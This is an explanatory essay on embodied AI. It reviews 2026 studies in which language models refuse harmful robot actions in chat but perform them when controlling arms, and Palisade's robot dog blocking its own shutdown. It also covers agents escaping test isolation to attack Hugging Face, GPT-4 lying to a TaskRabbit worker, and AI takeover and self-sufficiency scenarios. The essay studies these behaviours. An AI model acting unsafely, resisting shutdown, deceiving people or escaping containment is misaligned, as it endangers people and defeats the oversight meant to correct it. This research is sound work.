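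The tests used text, so they show what the models would have told a robot to do rather than what a robot did. The models are also several generations old. Refusals were rare in other early tests. In SafeAgentBench, a 2024 household simulation, agents rejected only 5 to 10% of hazardous instructions, according to the review *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026).

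Current models refuse requests in text much more often than earlier models, which seldom refused. It therefore now makes sense to ask whether they still refuse when they control a robot.

### The same model as a chatbot and as a robot

Three studies from October and November 2026 give the same model much the same request in conversation and in control of a robot.

The smallest study, Grover's *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm. Grover ran five trials of each of three instructions: put vitamins in the children's snack bowl, chocolate on the cat's platter, and a knife in the toy basket. When Grover showed the model the camera images and asked whether it would carry out the instruction, its answer was no all 15 times. When it controlled the arm, it refused none of the 15 and completed the harmful act in four. The other 11 attempts failed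 because of clumsiness.

During the task, the model's reasoning seems to have been almost entirely about movement. Of 464 requests for its next action, 95% produced a mention of grasping and only three produced a mention of harm. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the question "would you carry it out?" invites a judgement about safety, while the control program instructed the model to work toward the user's goal and to give up only if that goal could not be achieved.

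*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven proprietary models on five tasks with a two-armed robot. The models refused 73% of requests in text, but 19% when they saw camera images and commanded the positions of the robot's grippers in simulation. With the same kind of control on the real robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials.

Missing information explains some of this. None of the 174 runs in which a model set out to put a can of compressed air on a burner contained any mention of pressure, explosion or flammability. But when the models received a text description of the power bank and a request for a robot's plan, they refused 68 times out of 70. When they received the same description and controlled the simulated arms, they never refused. However, another of the five tasks is to stab a doll, which endangers nobody, so it is debatable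 how often a model should refuse it.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) makes the most careful comparison. It tested six models on eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks in which the instruction sounds harmless but the scene contains a hazard. Each model was given each task in six settings, ranging from a chat question about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm. Every setting included the information that revealed the hazard. The 11,480 episodes also included harmless versions of the tasks. On the hazardous versions, the rate of unsafe acts rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator.

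The whole increase came from the three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80% and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. The two GPT models stayed at or below 10% in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranged from 11% to 31% with no trend.

In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before acting. For example, DeepSeek noted that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas and decided to mention this in its report, but still poured the bleach. One of Alt's tasks also uses the hob and the compressed-air can. Across the six models, the can ended up on the hot hob in 6 of 60 episodes in the first chat setting and 28 of 60 in the simulator.

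In Alt's tests, models that refused at first sometimes gave in when a scripted operator insisted up to three times without giving any new information about the hazard. They gave in about twice as often in robot control as in chat, mostly after the first reassurance. The GPT models never gave in across 1,131 such episodes, but they left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished when they controlled the arm, though the simulator caused some of those failures. Even so, every model in Alt's robot-control settings either acted unsafely in at least a quarter of the hazardous episodes or left at least a fifth of the harmless tasks unfinished.

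Sun and colleagues found a steep drop in refusals among proprietary models and Alt found none, although both tested GPT-6 Astra. One possible reason is that Alt's robot could speak to the operator and stop at any time, which gave the model an easy way to decline. Another is that Alt's models used ready-made skills such as "pick" and "pour" and did not have to work out gripper positions. The ready-made skills can't be the full explanation, because the models Sun and colleagues tested refused only 25% of requests even when they wrote code with such skills.

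All three studies ran their robots with the same software, Inspect Robots, so a quirk in it could have affected all their results. Alt checked this for DeepSeek with a separate control program and got nearly the same number of unsafe episodes.

These experiments provide better evidence about the effect of moving from talking to acting than about the effect of having a body. Alt found no measurable effect from telling a model that it was the robot rather than an adviser to one. In the study by Sun and colleagues, refusals had already collapsed when the models only wrote code, and the physical robot made little further difference under gripper control. Alt also cites research in which software agents refused a request in conversation and then carried it out with their tools. The most likely explanation, which Alt proposes, is that developers' safety training covers conversations far better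 than control loops. If so, more training on robot control could narrow the gap, and the steadier proprietary models in SayDo suggest that this is feasible. Until then, a model's good record as a chatbot is weak evidence that it will control a robot safely.

### Robot constitutions and other safeguards

Google DeepMind has studied this problem as semantic safety, which means respecting the many common-sense limits that people take for granted, beyond avoiding collisions. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) gave models a constitution, a list of behavioural rules in ordinary language. They generated some constitutions automatically and had a program amend the rules. Amending one generated constitution raised the model's agreement with human judgements of safety from 68.7% to 80.6%.

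The ASIMOV benchmark measures how often a model's answers to questions about scenes and situations match human verdicts (*Gemini Robotics*, 2025). *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced a second version that added videos, more injury scenarios and tasks about physical constraints. A good score shows that a model can recognise danger, but the studies by Grover and Alt show that it may be a poor predictor of what the same model does with a robot arm.

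The latest model in this line, Gemini Robotics ER 2, appeared on 30 July 2026. The Google DeepMind (2026) model card reports significant gains in following safety instructions and monitoring human safety, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* calls ER 2 the company's safest model. These are the developer's own assessments, and neither Sun and colleagues nor Alt tested ER 2. The company also released a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, according to SiliconANGLE. Judging by its name, it may be a move towards testing what models do, which would be the right direction.

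Google DeepMind doesn't rely on the model's judgement alone. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes semantic, physical and operational safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others may cover. A collision sensor could stop an arm from hitting a child the planner had overlooked, but it would not stop the arm from gently placing a knife in the toy basket.

Grover proposes a simple safeguard for such cases. Before the robot moves, the control program asks the model whether it would carry out the instruction. This check would have stopped all 15 harmful trials and none of the 15 harmless ones. Grover tested it only on images from the start of each trial, so it might miss a danger that develops later, like the hot hob. Alt suggests a monitor that checks each pour or placement against the available records, and a rule that operators must acknowledge the specific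 hazard before overriding a refusal.

### A robot dog that prevented its shutdown

Safe behaviour includes accepting legitimate orders to stop as well as refusing harmful orders. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, an LLM controlling a robot dog prevented its own shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation.

Palisade had first reported resistance to shutdown in a software test, where a model working through maths problems learns that asking for the next one will lead to its shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind investigated this test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* and concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted because it took finishing the problems to be its main goal. When they stated clearly that shutdown had priority, the model complied in all 1,000 runs, even after they told it that a newer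 model would replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under these instructions.

The researchers conclude that the setting is poor evidence for a survival drive, although they don't rule one out. They see a risk of accidents from unclear instructions. A commenter objected that safety researchers have long worried about an AI resisting shutdown merely because staying on helps it finish a task, and that an explicit instruction may override that reasoning without removing it. One of the researchers replied that the experiment gives no evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation, which is much broader than wanting to finish the task at hand.

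Clear instructions may not fully stop robots from resisting shutdown. Palisade Research found that explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the robot dog's resistance in simulation but didn't eliminate it. The wording may be partly to blame, since Google DeepMind found Palisade's clarified prompts for the software setting less effective than its own. The dog's body can't have caused the resistance, because models without bodies had already shown the same behaviour. People's reluctance to switch off a robot is a separate obstacle to shutdown.

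## Whether a body confines an AI or extends its reach

If a robot dog blocks its own shutdown, someone can still pick it up and take out the battery. Nobody can do that to a program that runs on servers in several countries, so a body might seem to make an AI easier to control. But a body also lets a program move things, and many people who aren't worried about AI say that a chatbot can't do this because it is only text on a screen.

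### The claim that AI needs a body to be dangerous

Venkatesh Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, gives an elaborate philosophical version of this reassurance. His essay dates from the time of GPT-3, an LLM that came out before ChatGPT. Rao, a technology writer, accepts that AI can do damage. Drones can kill, and a faulty program can misread X-rays or lose billions in bad trades. He calls these normal engineering risks. What he considers nonsense is the special fear of a superintelligent AI with hostile aims of its own. His argument goes roughly as follows:

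1. "Intelligence" and "intention", in the sense that would justify a special fear, apply only to something with a point of view. The philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase for this is that there is something it is like to be that thing, as there presumably is for a bat.
2. A point of view develops out of coherent experience of a world, in which the self has a boundary and a place.
3. Text and images from the internet don't provide such experience. What an infant sees is about the room around it, while internet data is a junk heap of recordings without space, distance or a body.
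4. So there is nothing it is like to be GPT-3, and talk of a superintelligent version of it is meaningless.

Rao thinks a robot body is a more promising route to a point of view, because a robot is in one place and could come to care about protecting the matter it is made of. If developers trained an AI that way and then greatly increased its abilities, it might pose an alignment problem that deserves special attention. He considers this about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

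In a reply that another reader copied into the comments under Rao's essay, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that even if Rao is right that a powerful AI would have to learn in a robot body, people can train AI that way, so eventually somebody will. To feel safe, Rao would need to show that nobody will ever build such an AI, that it wouldn't want to crush humanity, or that it couldn't. Byrnes rejects all three because "never" is a very long time, nobody has solved the alignment problem, and he expects that engineers will eventually be able to run the equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann's brain a hundred times faster, in billions of copies.

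A mind that needed a body to develop wouldn't have to keep it. Its developers could move copies of it into simulated bodies, and then only computing power would limit the number of copies.

Byrnes's reply defeats the reassuring conclusion even if all of Rao's premises are true. The premises are also doubtful, especially the link between having a point of view and being dangerous. A chess program can beat every human player, and few people think it experiences the game. Rao answers that board games are closed worlds, and that if planning many moves ahead were enough for brilliance, a printed bus timetable would be brilliant too. A timetable is useless once roadworks close the street. A program that notices the closure and finds another route has the ability that matters for danger, whether or not it experiences anything. The practical question is therefore whether an AI without a body can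 keep pursuing a goal in the open world when its plans go wrong.

### What software agents did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises, two of them from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted several days. They seem to have mainly wanted to find out how the test's scoring worked.

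Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during incorrectly set-up tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that one model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did something their users didn't want, escaped from a test environment or made up results.

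The breaches at Hugging Face and the three other organisations came out of hacking tests, so the agents already had instructions to attack something. The breaches are therefore weak evidence about what AI would do if left to itself, but much stronger evidence about what it can do. Systems without any robots kept up a joint effort for days and did real damage to organisations that had no part in the tests. Rao could call this an engineering failure, and better isolation would probably have prevented it. But calling the risk normal is not very reassuring if it includes hundreds of programs coordinating an attack on an outside company.

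These incidents harmed computer systems, and there are no reports of injuries. A software agent can move physical objects only through a connected machine or a person.

### How AI can act through people

In a 2023 test, OpenAI's GPT-4 got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. In 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office, where it could ask Andon Labs staff to restock the shelves for an hourly fee. Researchers had arranged much of the help in both tests. The tests show that a program can easily ask people for physical work, but not that programs do so on their own initiative.

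Much more elaborate arrangements may be possible. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes all high-level decisions and people wear cameras, along with earpieces that tell them exactly what to do. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who is sceptical about fast progress in robotics, thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, describes a similar stage in which a superintelligent AI coaches unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones.

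If an AI with harmful aims works through people, each helper can refuse, make mistakes or go to the police. The AI could reduce this risk by persuading them, which some models are good at, or by dividing the job so that nobody sees its purpose, just as a courier doesn't know what is in the parcel. That might work for a few errands, but it would be much harder to keep thousands of engineers running a chip factory for years in a project directed against them.

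### Whether a body is a natural limit

*Embodiment is Not a Hurdle to AGI*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that bodies might make AI safer. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of mental work that people can. The essay, which presents itself as a thought experiment, claims that senses limit an agent to one stream of experience, on a scale that people can understand. It also claims that muscles and inertia put a buffer between thought and action, so that even moving a cup takes time and effort. An AI spread across a network might escape both limits, so the essay proposes embodiment as a deliberate design principle. It describes a range from AI that runs locally on phones, cars and factory robots to AI that runs on many distant servers at once, and doesn't insist on a single humanoid body.

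Whether these limits would hold depends on where the robot's model runs.

| Supposed limit | Robot with its model in a data centre | Robot with everything on board, no network and no copies |
|---|---|---|
| One stream of experience | No, the model can use cameras across the whole fleet | Yes |
| One location | Only for the limbs | Yes, until it reaches another computer |
| Slow action | Only for physical movement | Yes, although a punch is still fast |
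| Faults affect one machine | No, a bad update can reach every robot | Mostly, unless the robots share a design fault |

A delay between an AI's decision and its body's action makes people safer only if it gives them time to react. A robot's arm is slow compared with a computer chip, but it can still hit someone before they have time to move. A body does limit how fast a robot can travel, but it doesn't limit how fast the model controlling the robot can be copied elsewhere. A humanoid walking at 1 metre per second needs about 28 hours to cover 100 kilometres, excluding stops to recharge. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and an ordinary connection of 100 megabits per second can send that anywhere in the world in about 19 minutes.

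Remote updates create a further problem because they can introduce the same fault into every robot at once. Suppose a company has 10,000 robots, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of developing a dangerous fault on a given day. On average, one robot a day will go wrong. If all the robots instead share one model with the same daily chance of a dangerous fault, all 10,000 will go wrong at once about every 27 years on average. The average number of faulty robots per day is the same, but a city can cope with one faulty robot and probably not with 10,000 at once. Rao mentions a bad update that disables whole fleets of Teslas and causes pile-ups, and counts it among the normal engineering risks. That is fair, but the example also shows that separate bodies offer little protection when they run the same software.

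A body would confine an AI only if, at a minimum, all the computation happened on board, nobody could copy the model, and the robot had no network connection through which it could send messages, hire helpers or control other machines.

Even these conditions may not be enough, because a robot with hands can pick up someone's phone, plug in a network cable or walk to an unlocked computer. A laptop with no network connection in a locked room can do none of this. Confining an AI requires keeping all of its computation in one place and cut off from everything else, which is harder when it has arms and legs.

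A robot that met all three conditions would also be less useful. Its model would have to be fairly small, because a single data-centre chip can draw about a kilowatt, enough to drain a typical full-size humanoid's battery of about 2 kilowatt-hours in two hours even if the robot stood still. Robots couldn't learn from one another, and no operator could help from a distance when one got stuck. They would also be less safe in some ways, since the maker couldn't remotely fix a dangerous fault or order all the robots to stop.

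Developers would probably accept some of this. In 2025, Google DeepMind released a version of its robot model that runs entirely on the robot, which helps where the internet connection is slow or unreliable. Hospitals or nuclear plants might pay extra for robots without a network connection. But developers are very unlikely to give up copying, because the robot business depends on training a model once and installing it in every machine. If each robot had to learn separately for a year, a company with 10,000 customers would need 10,000 robot-years of training. A company could more realistically adopt a weaker version, in which it sends each update to a hundred robots, waits a week before sending it to the rest, and gives every robot a stop button that works without the model.

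### AI's dependence on human labour

AI depends on people to mine quartz for silicon, run chip factories, repair power lines and replace broken servers. In a January 2026 post, Ajeya Cotra of METR describes a self-sufficient AI population, which would include the AI systems and all the chips, power plants and robots they need to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. The AIs would have to repair and replace everything that wears out, and later find new materials and sources of power.

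Cotra argues that if an AI killed everyone today, its power supply would soon fail, so even an AI that cared nothing for people would have a reason to keep them alive. Enough capable robots would remove that reason, because they could maintain the power supply instead.

Dependence protects people less than this might suggest, because an AI could need people and still treat them badly, as slave owners did with the people they enslaved. Cotra also thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while people still did key physical tasks. The scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has an ending in which the race between companies and countries continues. In that ending, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future, and the big build-up of robots comes only in 2028. Dependence on human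 labour is therefore a fairly good reason to expect that AI won't exterminate everyone soon, but a weak reason to expect that people will stay in charge.

The number of people AI needs also matters. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI might be able to rely on people it had coerced or who had willingly joined it, long before it could do without humans.

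The same reasoning applies to the people who own the robots, even if the AI always does what they want. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that governments answer to their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers with large oil revenues can already ignore their people, and Binder warns that full automation could put every government in that position. Norway remained a democracy after becoming rich from oil, but it had strong democratic institutions beforehand. This suggests that countries should settle who controls the robots, and who gets the income from them, before robots do most of the work.

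### How fast robots could replace human workers

Binder's growth forecast is the most explicit. He uses official tables from 2017 that show what each of 402 American industries buys from the others and what machines and buildings it has. With a method from von Neumann, he calculates how fast the economy could grow if robots did all the work and factories put their output into building more factories. In the simplest case, 100 all-purpose machines build 110 more in a year while 10 wear out, so the economy doubles to 200 machines. With many industries, the growth rate is the fastest at which all of them can expand together, because extra robots are useless without the electricity to run them.

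Physical output would therefore double roughly every year. Even with construction delays, it would double in well under two years. If the economy used half its output for consumption, output would double every 20 months, and if it gave up fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one. Yearly doubling for a decade would multiply output about a thousandfold. Growth would start more slowly because today's economy produces few robots or machine tools. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two more to double again.

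Others expect even faster growth. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three phases: AI directs human workers, then machines reproduce without human help, and finally factories build things atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for output doubling every week. In a later Forethought interview, *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder still expects output to double roughly every year, even with heavy regulation.

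These are estimates of what would happen after AI could do all the work, not of when that will be. Binder says current systems aren't close, and he has tried and failed to automate his own job. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. Lee puts the chance of it within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

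Production is the easiest part of the disagreement to check. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Their report for the research group Epoch AI looks for the part that would run out first, which turns out to be the reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year:

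3 million reducers ÷ 6 per robot = 500,000 humanoids a year

This assumes no other industry gets any reducers, so the real limit is lower for now. But they aren't especially hard to make, and Denain and Rivière expect production to grow. Factories are a smaller obstacle. Producing 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. A new factory takes as little as six to nine months to build in China, but more than two years in most Western countries.

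Benjamin Todd estimates in *Once robots can do physical jobs* that converted car factories might produce a billion robots a year in under five years. Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026) reports a much lower forecast from the market research firm IDC.

| Forecast | Production | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| IDC, in Yeniçağ | 750,000 humanoids a year by 2030 | The market keeps growing |
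| Denain and Rivière | 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible | Demand surges at the end of 2027, with people running the factories |
| *AI 2027* | 1 million robots a month by the end of 2028 | Superintelligent AI directs the build-up |
| *Once robots can do physical jobs* | 1 billion robots a year in under five years | Robots can do physical jobs, and car factories switch to making them |

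If the million robots a month in *AI 2027* are humanoids, that is 12 million a year, which is 750 times the 2025 figure and above the range that Denain and Rivière find plausible two years later. But the scenario assumes a far more capable planner than they do, and it doesn't specify the type of robot. Factories already make about 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners, so the number alone shows little about whether robots could replace workers. *AI 2027* says its industrial zones would double their output in about a year if they had to operate on their own, which is close to Binder's estimate. In July 2025, its authors delayed their median date for the AI breakthroughs behind the scenario by a year and a half, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility.

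Robot production is growing fast, but its current growth is a poor guide to the 2030s. Even for the first half of 2026, estimates of humanoid shipments range from 19,100 to more than 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Total output can also double quickly when it starts small. The Chinese company PrimeBOT went from its 5,000th personal robot to its 10,000th in two weeks, as Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports. If it kept making 5,000 every two weeks, the next doubling would take four weeks and the one after that eight. Western companies have fallen well short of their plans. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reported that Tesla intended to build 5,000 humanoids in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, but was still testing its robot in-house.

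Falling prices should help. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* assumes costs drop 20% each time production doubles. IDC's figures suggest a slower decline so far. The average price of a humanoid fell 20% in a year, from $37,000 to $29,600, while shipments rose more than fivefold, or about 2.4 doublings. That is roughly 9% per doubling, though the mix of large and small robots probably changed as well.

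### Hands, repairs and missing knowledge

Lee's doubts are mostly about what the robots can do and how long they last. The human hand has many touch sensors, moves precisely and heals when it's cut. Robots can dance, but they have difficulty picking things up without crushing them. Cotra thinks poor control software is a bigger obstacle than poor hands. Binder agrees, and points out that amputees have farmed and welded with simple split hooks that have no sense of touch. Engineers could also redesign tools for robots instead of building robots that can hold human tools. Binder and Cotra are probably right about much factory work, but their argument is weaker for repairs in crawl spaces and up telephone poles, where the equipment is already installed and was designed for human hands.

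Durability may be the more serious problem. The number of robots in service is roughly annual production multiplied by how long each one lasts. If 10 million were made each year and each lasted five years, there would be about 50 million in service. If each lasted only a week, the kind of failure Lee worries about, fewer than 200,000 would be working at any time, unless repairs were quick and cheap.

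The same issue affects the cost. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. But if the robot works eight hours a day, and repairs, electricity and computing cost $20 an hour, it saves only $10 an hour and takes 375 days to pay for itself. A robot that breaks down for good after six months would not recover its purchase price.

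Some of the necessary knowledge isn't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep one particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these tasks because they can make money from it, and that a very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. How quickly AI systems learn unfamiliar physical jobs in the next few years should help show who is right.

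Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of many jobs and hire people for the rest. Lee's example is a mine in Chile that needs someone on site for the 1% of the work that robots can't do. Binder answers that if people had to do one task in 20, the economy could still grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, since everyone could move to the remaining tasks. This is a sound point about growth if people can retrain and relocate, but it doesn't show that AI could do without people, because an economy that needs them for 5% of its work would still stop if they were gone.

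### One robot and a billion robots

A single humanoid has almost no effect on AI's dependence on people. It can injure someone or open a door for a hacker, but it can't keep a power grid running. A million humanoids that only carry boxes wouldn't change much either. AI would still need people unless robots could do every job it relies on, including the rare repairs, and there were enough of them in the right places.

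Most of those robots wouldn't need to look human. Binder expects robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on wheels. A ban on androids would therefore do little to preserve AI's dependence on people. Humanoids may still matter at the end of the process, because many of the remaining jobs involve ladders, corridors and tools designed for people. Lee therefore sees them as an early warning. If robotics advances quickly but companies still buy few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people remain hard to replace.

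Robots may not be the only way for AI to become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks superintelligent AI might direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. Lee thinks that could take decades.

Cotra would like someone to map every step in the production of AI and estimate how many people could disappear without stopping production. Repeating the estimate each year would show how quickly production was becoming less dependent on people, whatever the machines looked like.

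## Why human-like robots can seem creepy

A robot with silicone skin and eyelashes is more likely to make people uneasy than a driverless excavator, even though the excavator could do far more damage. Some people take that unease as a warning that human-like robots are dangerous. Whether they are right depends on what causes the unease.

### The 1970 hypothesis

Masahiro Mori's *The Uncanny Valley* (2012) is the first authorised English translation of an essay he published in 1970, when he was a robotics professor in Tokyo. Its central graph plots how much affinity people feel for a figure against how humanlike the figure is. An industrial robot is near zero on both measures, and a toy robot with a face, arms and legs is halfway up a first peak in affinity. Close to full human likeness, affinity drops sharply below zero and people feel eeriness instead. Affinity then rises to a second peak,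 where healthy people are.

His example of the dip is a prosthetic hand with wrinkles, veins and fingerprints. Someone who takes it for a real hand and shakes it may be startled by the cold, limp grip. He claimed that movement makes the peaks higher and the dip deeper, so a realistic artificial hand gets eerier when its fingers start to close. He also described a robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka that had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face, and whose smile turned creepy at half speed.

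Mori based his graph on personal experience and conjecture, not data, according to Mara, Appel and Gnambs in *Human-like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*. His hypothesis is also harder to test because "human likeness", the graph's horizontal axis, sometimes means how a figure looks and sometimes what it represents. MacDorman (2025) points out in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley* that the graph ranks one Japanese theatre mask as far more human than another that looks just as realistic, apparently because the first represents an old man and the second a ghost from hell.

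### Whether the dip exists

*A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) pooled 72 studies. It measured the effect with Hedges' g, the difference between two average reactions divided by the standard deviation (the usual spread of the reactions), with a correction for small samples. The overall effect was 1.01. If reactions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reaction to an ordinary figure would be better than a randomly chosen reaction to an uncanny one about 76% of the time.

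| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| All effects except two outliers | 1.01 |
| Without the 66 least precise effects | 0.68 |
| From the first peak down into the dip | 0.64 |
| From the dip up to real people | 1.34 |
| Distorted faces | 1.46 |
| Existing robots, animated characters and people | 1.20 |
| The same, in three studies with standardised pictures | 0.82, but possibly zero |

The less precise results tended to show larger effects, which often happens when journals turn down small studies that find nothing. Without the less precise results, the effect shrank by about a third.

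The difference between the two sides of the dip matters more for the hypothesis. Any theory that people like other people best would imply that they prefer a real face to an android's. Mori's more unusual claim is that people also like an android less than a plainly mechanical robot, and the effect on that side was less than half as large. Distorted faces produced the largest effect of any major technique, but they also provide little evidence about robots, since nobody sells robots with such misplaced features.

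Mara and colleagues looked only at real robots, seen in person or in pictures and videos. They combined 131 evaluations from 49 studies with 3,556 participants in total. Liking rose with human likeness from low to medium levels, but researchers had tested too few highly human-like robots for them to draw a conclusion beyond that. Moving robots seemed more human than still ones but not necessarily more likeable, and they report that earlier studies rarely confirmed the claim about movement.

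Some studies found the full valley in robots, while others found a steady rise in liking or, in one case, two valleys. It is well established that some almost-human figures make people uneasy. It is much less certain that liking for robots in general follows Mori's curve, and his claim about movement has the least support.

### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed many causes for the unease. Four of them make fairly distinct predictions.

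| Explanation | Which figures should be eerie |
|---|---|
| Mismatched features | Those that look human in some respects and artificial in others, such as a human face with mechanical motion |
| Difficulty in assigning a category | Those that people find hardest to classify as human or machine |
| Disease avoidance | Those with signs of illness or death, such as pallor or blemished skin |
| Attribution of feeling | Machines that seem able to feel, whatever they look like |

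MacDorman thinks mismatch is currently the best-supported explanation. People learn from infancy to read faces and bodies in great detail, down to how far apart the eyes are, so a small error in a human-like face stands out when the same error in a teapot would not. Brain recordings show a stronger response to mismatched combinations, such as a human-like robot that moves mechanically. The reaction is also fast. In a 2024 experiment MacDorman cites, seeing a human-like robot for 50 milliseconds could produce about as much eeriness as seeing it for three seconds.

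Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, compared the predictions of nine classes of theory with the ratings of 136 people. The results favoured the idea that people feel uneasy when the parts of a familiar form don't fit together in the usual way. That would also explain why distorted animals can be eerie. Human likeness, the horizontal axis of Mori's graph, can't fully explain the unease, since a badly rendered cat isn't almost human.

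Some evidence also supports the category explanation. People take longer to classify uncanny figures, and this delay was one of the larger effects in the pooled studies. But people would also be slow to classify a face with mismatched features, so the delay doesn't show which problem causes the unease. Karl MacDorman and Debaleena Chattopadhyay tried to separate the two possible causes in 2016. They found that the uncanny effect increased when a figure's realism was less consistent, but not when its category was more uncertain.

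Fitzpatrick, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks*, confirmed that people find androids and realistic silicone masks hard to tell from real faces, but found no convincing difference in the brain's responses to them. They used still images, so they could not test for a clash between a face and its movement.

Disease avoidance fits the finding by Diel and colleagues that fear and disgust predict ratings of "eerie" better than anxiety does. It also fits Mori's placement of corpses at the bottom of the dip for still figures. It less easily explains why people can also be unsettled by a computer with no body, which has no skin to look ill.

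### Machines that seem to feel

In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) distinguish two capacities that people see in a mind. Agency is the capacity to plan and act, and experience is the capacity to feel, for example, hunger, pain or fear. They propose that people readily accept machines with agency but find machines with experience unnerving, because people think of machines as unable to feel.

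In the first experiment, 120 people recruited in subway stations and campus dining halls watched 12-second videos of Kaspar, a child-like robot. Some saw its human-like face, and others saw it from behind, where only wiring and electrical parts were visible. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), average unease was 1.77 among people who saw the face and 1.32 among those who saw the wiring. People who saw the face also thought the robot had slightly more capacity to feel, but not more capacity to plan, and the perceived capacity to feel was what predicted unease.

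In the second experiment, which showed no face, forty-five people read about a supercomputer called the Delta-Cray. One version of the text described it only as very powerful, another as able to plan and control itself, and a third as able to feel some form of hunger, fear and other emotions. People found the third computer by far the most unnerving, rating it 3.27, compared with 1.36 for the one that could plan and 1.22 for the one that was only powerful.

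In the third experiment, 44 people saw a picture of a man. They rated him 1.88 for unease when the text called him quite normal, 1.98 when it said he couldn't plan, and 2.88 when it said he couldn't feel pain, pleasure or fear. People therefore seem to be uneasy about a person without feelings as well as a machine that has them.

The samples were small, and the two videos of Kaspar differed in much more than perceived feeling. Comparing one face with one set of wires also can't reveal a valley, which would require at least a third, intermediate robot. Gray and Wegner caution that they used few stimuli and that the uncanny valley probably has several causes. Monkeys also react to almost-real monkey faces, and thoughts about machine consciousness are probably not the reason.

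Stein and Ohler (2017), in *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, ran a better-controlled test in virtual reality. Participants found the same empathic characters eerier when they believed an AI, rather than a person, was controlling them, so appearance can't explain the difference. But appearance often outweighs beliefs about whether a machine can feel. In a later statistical comparison of many experiments, MacDorman found that telling people a machine could feel made almost no difference to how eerie they found it once they also saw it.

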